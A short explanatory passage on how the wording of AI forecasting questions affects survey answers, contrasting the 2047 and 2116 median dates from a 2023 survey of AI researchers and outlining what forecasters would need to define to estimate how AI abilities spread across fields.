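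The wording of a forecasting question can affect the answers even more than the tasks it covers. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can do every human occupation. A machine that could do every task would seem able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably reflects how people responded to the wording. To estimate how quickly an AI's abilities would spread, forecasters would have to name the first field, define superhuman performance in it, and predict how much later the AI would reach expert level in most other fields.
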